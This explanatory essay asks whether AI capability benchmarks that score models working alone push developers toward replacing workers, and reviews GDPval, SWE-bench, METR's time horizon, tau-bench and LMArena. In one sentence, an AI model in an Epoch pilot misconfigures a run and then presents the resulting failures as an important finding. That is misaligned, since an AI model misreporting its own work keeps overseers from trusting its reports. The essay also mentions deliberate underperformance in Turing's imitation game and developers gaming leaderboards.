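# Do capability benchmarks push AI developers toward replacing people rather than assisting them?

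## What the claim is and what its terms mean

AI developers compare their models on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be exam questions with known answers, or faults in a program that the model has to repair. Most popular benchmarks test a model by itself, with no person involved, according to *AI should not be an imitation game*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project page by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson, who want to change this. They and other critics argue that this is harmful because developers who compete on how well a model does a job by itself will build systems that replace the people who do that job, and neglect systems that would help them do it better.

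### One contract, scored two ways

Suppose a law firm wants an AI model for drafting supply contracts. It writes instructions for twenty contracts, and senior lawyers mark every finished contract out of 100 without knowing who or what drafted it.

In the usual kind of test, the model receives a brief and returns a contract without human help. Its average mark is its solo score. The model may well be an agent, which is an AI model that finishes a task by taking many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent might look up a statute, search the firm's old contracts, write a draft and correct it. Its score is still a solo score, because no person took part. The firm also asks some of its lawyers to draft from the same briefs without AI, and their average mark is the human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: AI Evaluation Should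 Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers typically call a problem "solved" once the best system, working autonomously, beats a human baseline.

For a team score, a lawyer and the model draft the contract together. Uplift is the team score minus what the lawyer achieves without AI. Synergy is a higher bar: the team has to beat both the lawyer alone and the model alone. With invented marks for two models, the results might look like this:

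| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solo score | 74 | 78 |
| Human baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Team score | 81 | 76 |
| Uplift | 11 | 6 |
| Synergy | yes | no |

Model B ranks above model A on a leaderboard of solo scores, but a firm that intends to keep its lawyers should buy model A. Lawyers gain six marks from working with B, so B would look like a success in a study that measured only uplift. Yet B's contracts score higher when no lawyer works on them, so an employer looking only at marks could accept the uplift result and still conclude that it should replace the lawyers.

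A centaur evaluation is a test that scores a person and an AI model as a team, with its interface and scoring rule stated openly. The interface determines what the person and the model can each see and do. Because testing people is slow and expensive, an evaluator may replace the person with a simulated user, an AI model that plays the human's part. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that the field has no widely trusted simulators yet.

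Human baselines are becoming a problem too. The essay *Cyborg evals* describes this in software, where almost all engineers now depend heavily on language models. An engineer working without one today would be much slower than engineers were before such models existed. Using these engineers as the baseline makes a model's solo score look more superhuman and its uplift look larger.

### A job is a bundle of tasks

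Economists who study automation treat a job as a set of tasks. A lawyer, for example, drafts contracts, interviews clients, negotiates and advises on risk. Technology can take over a task (automation), make the worker better or faster at a task she keeps (augmentation), or create tasks that nobody did before.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with the work of an electrician. A robot that installs cable takes over one of the electrician's tasks. An electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool speeds up work the electrician already does. Ethernet, fibre optics and heating that responds to room occupancy created tasks that required new expertise. Such new tasks have mattered a great deal. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

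Their full scheme has two more categories. One is better machinery for a task that machines already help with, such as a lighter, faster cable stripper. The other is tools that let less expert workers do what experts used to do. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can take a blood-oxygen reading that once needed someone to draw the blood, someone to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. Of the five categories, Acemoglu and his co-authors call only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. Plain augmentation does not qualify, because a tool that assists workers can also reduce their earnings. If faster tools push the price of cabling down by more than output rises, cable installers earn less.

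Automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives the example of radiology, where an AI system may read mammograms better than a radiologist but do none of the job's other twenty-six tasks, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing a care plan with other doctors. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates today's language models and is not a reliable guide to what AI can do now, but the distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't depend on it.

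A job can also survive while the skill it requires loses its market value. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a system that talks "any kid with a screwdriver" through aircraft maintenance. The airline would still need someone to do the work, so its headcount might not fall, but it would have no reason to keep paying for certified expertise. "Replacement" can therefore mean that a person loses a task, a job or the market value of a skill, and evidence of one of these losses is not evidence of the others.

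Whether a tool automates or augments also depends on how much of the work one considers. Software that writes the first draft of a contract has automated drafting, but if the lawyer spends the freed afternoon negotiating better terms, it has also augmented the lawyer. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that the distinction "can be trickier in practice", and other economists are more critical of it. In the interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb sides with those who reject the formula "augmentation good, automation bad". In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Joshua Gans reacts similarly to the paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors, doubting that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. These objections weaken sweeping verdicts on a whole technology more than they weaken a claim about one named task, where one can check whether a person still does it.

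### From the imitation game to the "Replacement Paradigm"

The critics trace the practice of testing machines against people back to Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an "imitation game". An interrogator first exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The people in this test compete against the machine or judge it, and none of them work with it.

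Turing saw that an interrogator could identify the machine by its perfect arithmetic, so under this scoring a machine that plays well has to make mistakes on purpose and hide the skill a colleague would most want from it. Turing also granted that a machine might think very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could win the game. He closed with the hope that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Still, he meant the game as a workable substitute for a question about thinking, not as a plan for the labour market.

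*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) instead proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the clerical work. J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on clerical work that put him in a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, in which the remaining operators mostly do whatever proved infeasible to automate.

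Licklider is a slightly awkward figure to cite in support of augmentation, though. In his partnership, the machine does the tasks that fill most of a researcher's day, so the partnership consists largely of automation. He also expected it to end, conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after an interim that might last 15 years, or "10 or 500".

Brynjolfsson brought the two traditions together in 2022. He uses the term "Turing Trap" for a situation in which machines substitute for human labour so well that workers lose their bargaining power, and with it any means of improving their lot. Researchers are drawn towards it partly because copying a human skill is a convenient project, since the human shows that the task is possible. Businesses and governments have other reasons, including labour costs and tax rules. Brynjolfsson counters the appeal of imitation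 with a thought experiment. If someone had automated every task in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to weaving tunics, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing close to modern living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. He is criticising the goal of human-like AI, and he mentions metrics only in passing.

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) start from the premise that evaluations direct research. They ask the field to make more use of centaur evaluations, which test people and AI working together. In their plain-language summary, they suggest having many people do a writing or coding task with different models and comparing the outcomes. Haupt writes on the project page that without such evaluations, "we self-inflict automation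 on our society unnecessarily."

At the same conference in 2026, Jan Kulveit, Gavin Leech, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Raymond Douglas used the term "Replacement Paradigm" for the current practice of benchmarking an AI system alone against a human alone, with the tacit aim of replacing the human at each task. They object that researchers often treat the AI's solo performance as the only thing worth measuring. They would still keep solo tests, and they accept that a self-driving car needs one.

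The two papers have overlapping but different motives. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, as Kulveit and his co-authors read them, want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit's group shares the worry about displaced workers but also wants team evaluations for their effect on the models. A developer whose model has to raise a team score has reason to make it ask clarifying questions, admit uncertainty, adapt to the person and help that person learn. The difference is one of emphasis, since Haupt and Brynjolfsson also list helpfulness and interpretability among the things a centaur evaluation can measure directly. It still affects what would count as a refutation. If benchmarks turned out to have no effect on employment, the economic reason for changing them would be much weaker, but a model that cooperates well would still be worth having.

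Both are position papers, which argue for a claim without setting out to test it. Kulveit and his co-authors support the statement that benchmarks steer AI progress by citing a 2015 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. A 2015 paper about one contest is weak evidence for a claim about what the largest AI companies build today.

### The four links

Taken apart, the claim says four things:

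1. The leading benchmarks reward working alone.
2. Scores change what developers build.
3. Skill at working alone and skill at assisting come apart.
4. The result is more replacement than market forces would have produced anyway.

The full claim depends on all of them, but a narrower conclusion that matters to a buyer choosing a model does not. If the leading benchmarks score work a model does alone, and skill at working alone is a poor guide to skill at assisting, then the published scores are a poor guide to which model will help the buyer's staff, regardless of how they affect the industry.

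Reading the rules of benchmarks is mostly enough to tell whether they reward working alone. For each benchmark that developers report when they launch a model, the test is whether a person takes part in the task and whether the model can gain anything by asking that person a question. If the answer is almost always no, benchmarks do reward working alone. This part of the claim fails if developers also compete seriously on benchmarks where a person and a model produce the work together. Some cases will fall in between. In some benchmarks a person only votes on which of two answers is better, which makes them a judge, like the interrogator in Turing's test. Others use a simulated user, which tests how a model handles a conversation but doesn't show that anyone did better work.

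It is harder to show that scores change what developers build. Good evidence would be a developer moving staff, training data or money towards a kind of task because a benchmark for it had appeared, or abilities rising quickly where a prominent test existed and slowly on similar work where none did. But a developer's plans can also determine which benchmarks it uses. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, the goal at the centre of its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company with that goal would want agents that work alone whatever the leaderboards measured, and would pick benchmarks to match. If developers choose tests to suit products they had already decided to build, a close fit between scores and products doesn't show that the tests influenced what they built.

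To test whether working alone and assisting are different skills, researchers can rank the same models by solo score and by how much they improve someone else's work. Nearly identical rankings would undermine the claim, because developers pursuing solo scores would also be building the best assistants. *CentaurBench* (August 2026) compared models this way and found only a modest correlation between the rankings, though the worker receiving help was a weaker AI model and not a person. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Across a wide range of ability, the two rankings will probably agree, because a much better model tends to be better at everything. Agreement could be far weaker among the few top models, which are the ones buyers and developers mostly care about.

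Testing the last link requires estimating how much replacement there would have been with different benchmarks, which nobody can observe. Layoffs that employers blame on AI cannot establish the link, because firms were buying machines to save on wages long before these benchmarks existed. It would help to compare occupations with similar pay and technical difficulty, some of which had prominent solo benchmarks early and some of which did not. If replacement came sooner or went further in the benchmarked occupations, that would be real evidence for the link. If replacement followed labour costs regardless of where the benchmarks were, the benchmarks would be a result of the push towards replacement, and changing them would do little to slow it.

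## What the leading benchmarks reward

Four questions, put to a benchmark's published rules, show how far it rewards working alone:

1. Who does the work? It could be a model alone, a person and a model together, or a model talking to a simulated user.
2. What is the human there for? A partner produces part of the work. A yardstick supplies the human baseline. A judge marks the result. Some tests have no human in them at all.
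3. Does partial help earn credit? A draft contract with two bad clauses might still save a lawyer most of a day, but under some scoring rules it is worth nothing.
4. Does asking a question help or hurt the score? A good assistant with an unclear brief asks what the client meant. If nobody in the test can answer, the model does better to guess.

| Benchmark | Who does the work | What the human is there for | Does partial help earn credit? | What a question does |
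|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work in 44 occupations) | Model alone | Yardstick and judge | No: the work wins, ties or loses | Hurts, since nobody answers |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Model alone | Yardstick and judge | No: a client would accept it or not | Hurts, since nobody answers |
| Epoch Automation Reports (one research group's own tasks) | Model alone | Yardstick and judge | Some: each item on a marking list counts | Hurts, since nobody answers |
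| SWE-bench family (software repairs) | Model alone | Absent | No: the tests pass or fail | Hurts, since nobody answers |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | Model alone | Standard-setter: would a maintainer merge it? | None for helping the maintainer | Only the finished change counts |
| METR's time horizon (mostly software tasks) | Model alone | Yardstick | No | Hurts, since nobody answers |
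| tau-bench (customer service) | Model, talking to a simulated customer | Absent | No: the final records are right or wrong | Often helps |
| LMArena (votes between two answers) | Model, answering a visitor's own request | Judge | Yes, if the voter likes it | Depends on the voter |

None of the benchmarks in the table includes a human partner. This strongly supports the first link in the argument, but the benchmarks differ in ways that matter to a buyer, and some come closer than others to measuring assistance.

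### Professional work with a professional as the yardstick

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers an unusually wide range of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced for it, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the 220 public tasks, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's deliverable with the professional's, without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. At launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time.

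Patwardhan and colleagues list two limitations of their test: the prompt has to contain everything the model needs, and the test leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people. They also tried prompts less than half as long, which no longer explained where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A junior employee with the same brief would have asked somebody. The experiment had no way to give credit for asking, so it measured how well GPT-5 guesses what the prompt left out.

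More recent GDPval scores are much higher, but they come from a different procedure and are not comparable with the 47.6 per cent. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, uses a language model as the judge and reports a mean score over four runs, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Its version covers 213 of the public tasks, and its *APEX Benchmarks* page lists 132 more that the company added. The scores are useful for comparing models with each other, but the ranking depends on the tasks. On the public tasks, Grok 4.6 scores 86.0 per cent, Opus 5 85.6 and Fable 5 only 78.6. On the extended benchmark, Fable 5 leads with 65.3 per cent, against 62.9 for Opus 5 and 61.8 for Grok 4.6, so a buyer who relied on the public tasks would have picked a different model. Perhaps some developers trained on tasks like the public ones, or perhaps Mercor's tasks are harder in ways that suit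 Fable 5. Mercor has a commercial interest in the first explanation, since it sells fresh tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is more openly about replacement. Its subtitle is "Measuring AI Automation of Remote Work". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the benchmark. The Decoder reports that it consists of 240 freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

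The launch result of 2.5 per cent, which people still quote, is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. The Decoder gives 16.1 for Fable 5. The roughly sixfold rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent took about eight months.

A model with a low automation rate may still be useful on the projects it fails. Suppose an agent produces a building plan with the staircase in the wrong place. The client would reject it, so it scores the same as a blank page, though an architect might fix it in twenty minutes. The index can't distinguish a model that often gets this close from one that never does.

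Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives partial marks. Earlier in 2026, the group argued for repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people do regularly at work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried this on his own job in February, and the models failed every task. The October version, the Epoch Automation Reports, gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have, then made one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

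In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent, meaning that their work met 65 per cent of the items Epoch would use to assess an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every piece if a colleague had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test. A supervisor who spotted this could have corrected the setting, but the rubric cannot measure how much that would have improved the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November rerun with newer models, including those two, and again none met the employee standard.

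### GDPval's estimate of an expert working with a model

The GDPval paper goes a step further than the other tests by asking how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. In the simplest version, the expert gets one deliverable from the model and reviews it. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert takes to review its work, H is the time the expert would need without AI, and w is the chance that the model's work beats the expert's.

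Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and won 39 per cent of its comparisons with experts. An expert who tries GPT-5 first, reviews its output and redoes the task when the output falls short would take roughly 360 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. Leaving out the time for review and rework would make GPT-5 look 90 times faster than a person. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, and an expert who tried it first would have finished about an hour later than one who ignored it.

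The formula also has consequences that Patwardhan and colleagues don't state. With these review times, a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28 per cent of comparisons. Even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because checking its work would still take 109 minutes. If GPT-5 could halve the review time, perhaps by showing its sources and flagging uncertain figures, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 305. To save as much by producing better work, GPT-5 would have to raise its win rate from 39 to about 52 per cent. Only the second improvement would be sure to raise GDPval's headline score.

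This is still an estimate, and no expert worked with a model to produce it. The review times come from the graders, and the task times come from experts' own reports, which other experts checked. The calculation also treats every losing draft as waste. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic and 23 per cent better than the human's. About half were "acceptable but subpar", and a working professional might well have edited those instead of starting again. The estimate also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 per cent of the failures. These two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and only a trial with real experts could show which is larger.

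### Software repairs and METR's time horizon

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report and the code from a real open-source project, then tests the change the model writes. The original set has 2,294 tasks, and the best model in the 2023 launch paper solved about 2 per cent of them. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a well-known subset, in February 2026. The harder SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, on which the best model scored about 23 per cent at launch in 2025. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, a news report from June 2026, gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3 per cent.

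A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. Of the coding benchmarks here, FrontierCode comes closest to rewarding good teamwork, because maintainers care whether they can understand and look after the code. But a developer working with the model may also want to steer it partway through, or to understand the fix well enough to write the next one.

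METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses people as a yardstick in a different way. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work unattended for two hours.

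METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. The leading model's horizon was then around 50 minutes, a figure now long out of date. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty follows from the formula. To estimate h well, METR needs tasks that models often fail, and as models improve, those tasks get longer and timing people on them gets more expensive.

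Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to using human completion time to measure a task's difficulty, because it also depends on how able the people are. The more important limitation for the question here is that a long time horizon is little evidence that a model can hand over a half-finished job in a state someone else can use. METR's separate trials of developers using AI do involve people at work.

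### Tests that include a conversation

In tau-bench, asking questions can raise an agent's score. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the benchmark in 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer who might want, say, to change a flight. The agent being tested has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and update the records. A program then checks whether the final records are correct. At launch, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. On the retail tasks, its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 per cent.

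In the telecom tasks of the successor, tau2-bench, the simulated customer has to do some of the work, such as changing a setting on a phone, while the agent explains how. Models did noticeably worse on these tasks than when they controlled everything themselves, which suggests that guiding someone is a separate skill. They have since improved, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 98.7 per cent on the telecom tasks for GPT-5.2.

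In tau-bench, the person in the conversation is the customer and the model does the job of a call-centre worker, so it isn't a benchmark for augmentation. A developer could use the benchmark to build an excellent replacement for that worker. A version that tested augmentation would put a human agent on the phone with the customer and have the model suggest answers, look up the policy or point out a mistake.

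Leaderboards built on people's preferences are a harder case. On LMArena, a visitor types in a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. If the models have ratings a and b, the leaderboard treats the chance that the first one wins as

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and it chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Equal ratings give each model an even chance. LMArena also has a board for agents, and Improvado, a software company, reports that Fable 5.1 leads it, though with error bars that overlap those of its rivals.

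This is arguably the fairest of the tests to a good assistant. Visitors bring their own problems, no right answer is fixed in advance, and people can vote for a model that gives a useful partial answer or asks a sensible question. But they vote after reading the answers, and most of the value of help comes later. A lawyer might prefer the more fluent draft and discover days later that one of its clauses is void. The leaderboard also doesn't record what visitors could have done by themselves, so it cannot measure uplift. A high rating is evidence that people like a model's answers, which developers have good reason to want, but it is weak evidence that people do better work with the model.

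### Which work gets tested

A benchmark's rules determine how a model has to work, but it also matters which jobs have benchmarks. Wang and colleagues examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. Human checkers agreed with about 90 per cent of the matches they examined.

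Computing and mathematics dominated, with 8,622 of the 19,179 examples, though the field accounts for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Some of the mismatch is unsurprising, since nobody expects a language model to lay bricks. But plenty of office work gets very little attention either:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
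| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The pattern in skills bears more directly on the critics' claim. Benchmark tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, with minimal coverage of O\*NET's "Interacting with Others" category, which is part of most jobs. The benchmarks score models without a human partner, and they also mostly avoid the parts of work that involve other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, saying that benchmark builders favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. That plausibly explains the neglect of management, where goals are vague and results take months to appear, without assuming that anyone set out to replace programmers.

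The map counts tasks, so it can't show how much each benchmark matters to developers. A test that every large company reports gets no more weight than an obscure one of the same size. The catalogue also includes exceptions, such as ColBench, in which the model works with a simulated human collaborator on code and web pages. Wang and colleagues, however, group ColBench with the automatically generated benchmarks that capture only simplified fragments of real work.

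A second map shows that such counts can overstate how well benchmarks cover work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The other 17 are physical or managerial. Of the 21 benchmarks matched to "Assisting and Caring for Others", nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and another is WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. One of the two matched to "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is the bar exam. A match in a table like this means that a benchmark touches on knowledge someone might use in the activity, not that it tests whether a model can do the activity or help a person do it.

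In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake for benchmarks to follow the distribution of jobs. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but it also means that expected revenue determines whose work is tested first.

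The need for difficult tasks also distorts the selection. A benchmark must include tasks that models fail, or it can't distinguish between them, but an assistant may provide most of its value on easier tasks. APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark for banking, consulting and legal work, uses tasks that professionals wrote from scratch. Reviewers then used language models to make some of them harder, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how unrepresentative of actual work this made them.

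### Why evaluators test models alone

There are good reasons to leave people out of a benchmark, most obviously cost. SWE-bench needs no human participants once its tests are written, so a developer can run it every night on each new version of a model. GPT-5 finished an average GDPval task in under five minutes, while a professional needed almost seven hours.

The argument from cost is weaker for GDPval as a whole, however, because its grading already takes a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, and each comparison took over an hour, for a total of around 2,000 hours per model. Having an expert do every task once with the model would add about 1,500 hours if the model saved no time. That is a serious expense, but less than the grading already takes. OpenAI's automated grader could free up some of those grading hours. It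 agrees with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71 per cent of the time.

Repeatability is a better reason to test models without people. A tester can wipe a model's memory and run the same task again. A lawyer who has drafted a contract with one model can't forget it before trying the next, so each new model needs new lawyers or new contracts. The lawyers will differ in skill and experience with AI, and in a small group those differences can be larger than the difference between two models. A developer would have trouble using such a test to find out whether last week's change to the model helped.

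Safety is another reason to test models alone. Governments and developers need to know whether a model can break into a computer network by itself, or carry out AI research that speeds up the building of its successors, regardless of how well it works with people. A team score would not show this, because nobody could tell how much of the result came from the person. METR's November update concerns these abilities, and testing the model alone is the right way to measure them. Patwardhan and colleagues make a related argument about the economy. Figures on adoption and growth appear long after a technology does, so a direct test of what models can do gives earlier notice. Both arguments apply to people who want to prepare for automation, including those who would like to slow it down.

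### Measuring replacement and recommending it

A benchmark can measure how far a model could replace a person without implying that it should. JobBench, another test of agents on professional work, conflates the two when it summarizes GDPval's question, in its own words, as "What fraction of a human's job is economically valuable to automate?" OpenAI's paper presents GDPval as a way to track what models can do, and it includes several pages on experts who use models.

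JobBench instead selects tasks based on which work people want automated, and it describes the professional as a collaborator. This is a useful change, but the agents still work through a folder of files and earn points on a rubric. A developer who competed on JobBench would be building a system that does unwanted chores alone. Many workers would welcome that, but it is still automation, and the professional has no part in it after the tasks are chosen.

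People usually infer a recommendation to automate when they interpret a benchmark score. The "automation rate" in the Remote Labor Index is the share of projects where the machine's work is good enough for a client, but it sounds like the share that should go to a machine. To decide which projects to give to a machine, an employer would also need the score for people working with it, which these benchmarks leave out. In the law-firm example, model A beat the unaided lawyers, but lawyers working with it wrote the best contracts.

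Sometimes the step from measuring a task to replacing the people who do it is small and sensible. Epoch's evaluation included a basic chart-making task, and Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues removed the task, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

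## How a benchmark score can change what developers build

A benchmark that scores AI working alone affects products only if a higher score gets a developer something it wants. The score might win customers or prestige among researchers. The tasks can also be useful, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks. There is direct evidence for each of these routes, but much of it shows only that developers care about scores, not that scores changed what they built.

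### Scores as advertising

When developers announce a model, they usually include a table of its benchmark scores beside those of rival models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) describes SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, as one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list". These tables are so standard that *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to choose which benchmarks to check for errors. It draws part of its list from five recent launches, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and keeps the benchmarks that at least two developers reported.

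Customers seem to be wary of benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product development about how they used benchmarks. A low score could stop a team from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Product teams often found that public benchmarks were too far from their own use and wrote internal ones. If most buyers behave this way, developers have a strong reason to avoid a low score but less reason to chase the last few points. The interviews took place in September 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and the sample is too small to represent the market.

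Developers nevertheless put effort into gaining the last few points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later known as LMArena, and found that a few companies could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. But in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

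Developers would not report their scores selectively if scores were worthless. But selective reporting can raise a score without improving the product, so it doesn't clearly support the claim that scores determine what developers build. Singh and her co-authors point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

Gaming may also be less widespread than the Llama 4 case suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated ability on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their ability on ten that none of them had. Estimated ability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of normal progress, and a difference that small could easily have arisen by chance. This is decent evidence against heavy tuning to individual tests. It is little help in judging the critics' claim, however,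 because models work without a human partner in both groups of benchmarks. If developers had neglected assistance to concentrate on solo work in general, scores in both groups would have risen together and the comparison would have shown no difference.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examined whether developers respond to competition with one another. Using LMArena votes and data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, they found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail their rivals. This could happen because rankings guide investment, or because catching up is easier than leading, since a company that is behind can copy methods that already work. Developers kept distinct strengths even as the top of the ranking became more crowded, so a shared leaderboard had not made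 their models interchangeable.

### Prestige and funding

Benchmarks influence researchers more than customers. Hardy and her co-authors found that academics generally accepted them as measures of progress, and that a benchmark's existence alone could make a sub-field grow. They recount a history going back to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a standard test for turning speech into text. Researchers could then make a small change to a system, run the test, keep the change if the score went up and try again. This "hill climbing" works best with a test that is quick and cheap to repeat, so solo benchmarks have an advantage in attracting research, even from people who would prefer to study assistance.

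High benchmark scores may also attract investment. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a loop in which investors favour companies with high scores, and those companies then have more to spend on raising their scores. They simulated this loop, with AI models playing the developers, funders and regulators. They set the simulated benchmarks to give more weight to reasoning and coding than users' needs would justify and, early on, too little to communication. Because they built in that mismatch, it isn't evidence about real benchmarks, and they present their results as hypotheses to test. In the simulation, keeping the questions and their weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

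### When a test becomes a training exercise

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the strategies that scored well more likely. A benchmark task that a program can grade already has a grader, so a developer can train a model on that task or on thousands of similar ones.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks, partly because teams at AI companies inevitably build training environments close to them. He added that "training on the test set is a new art form". An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a folder of code or a working copy of a website.

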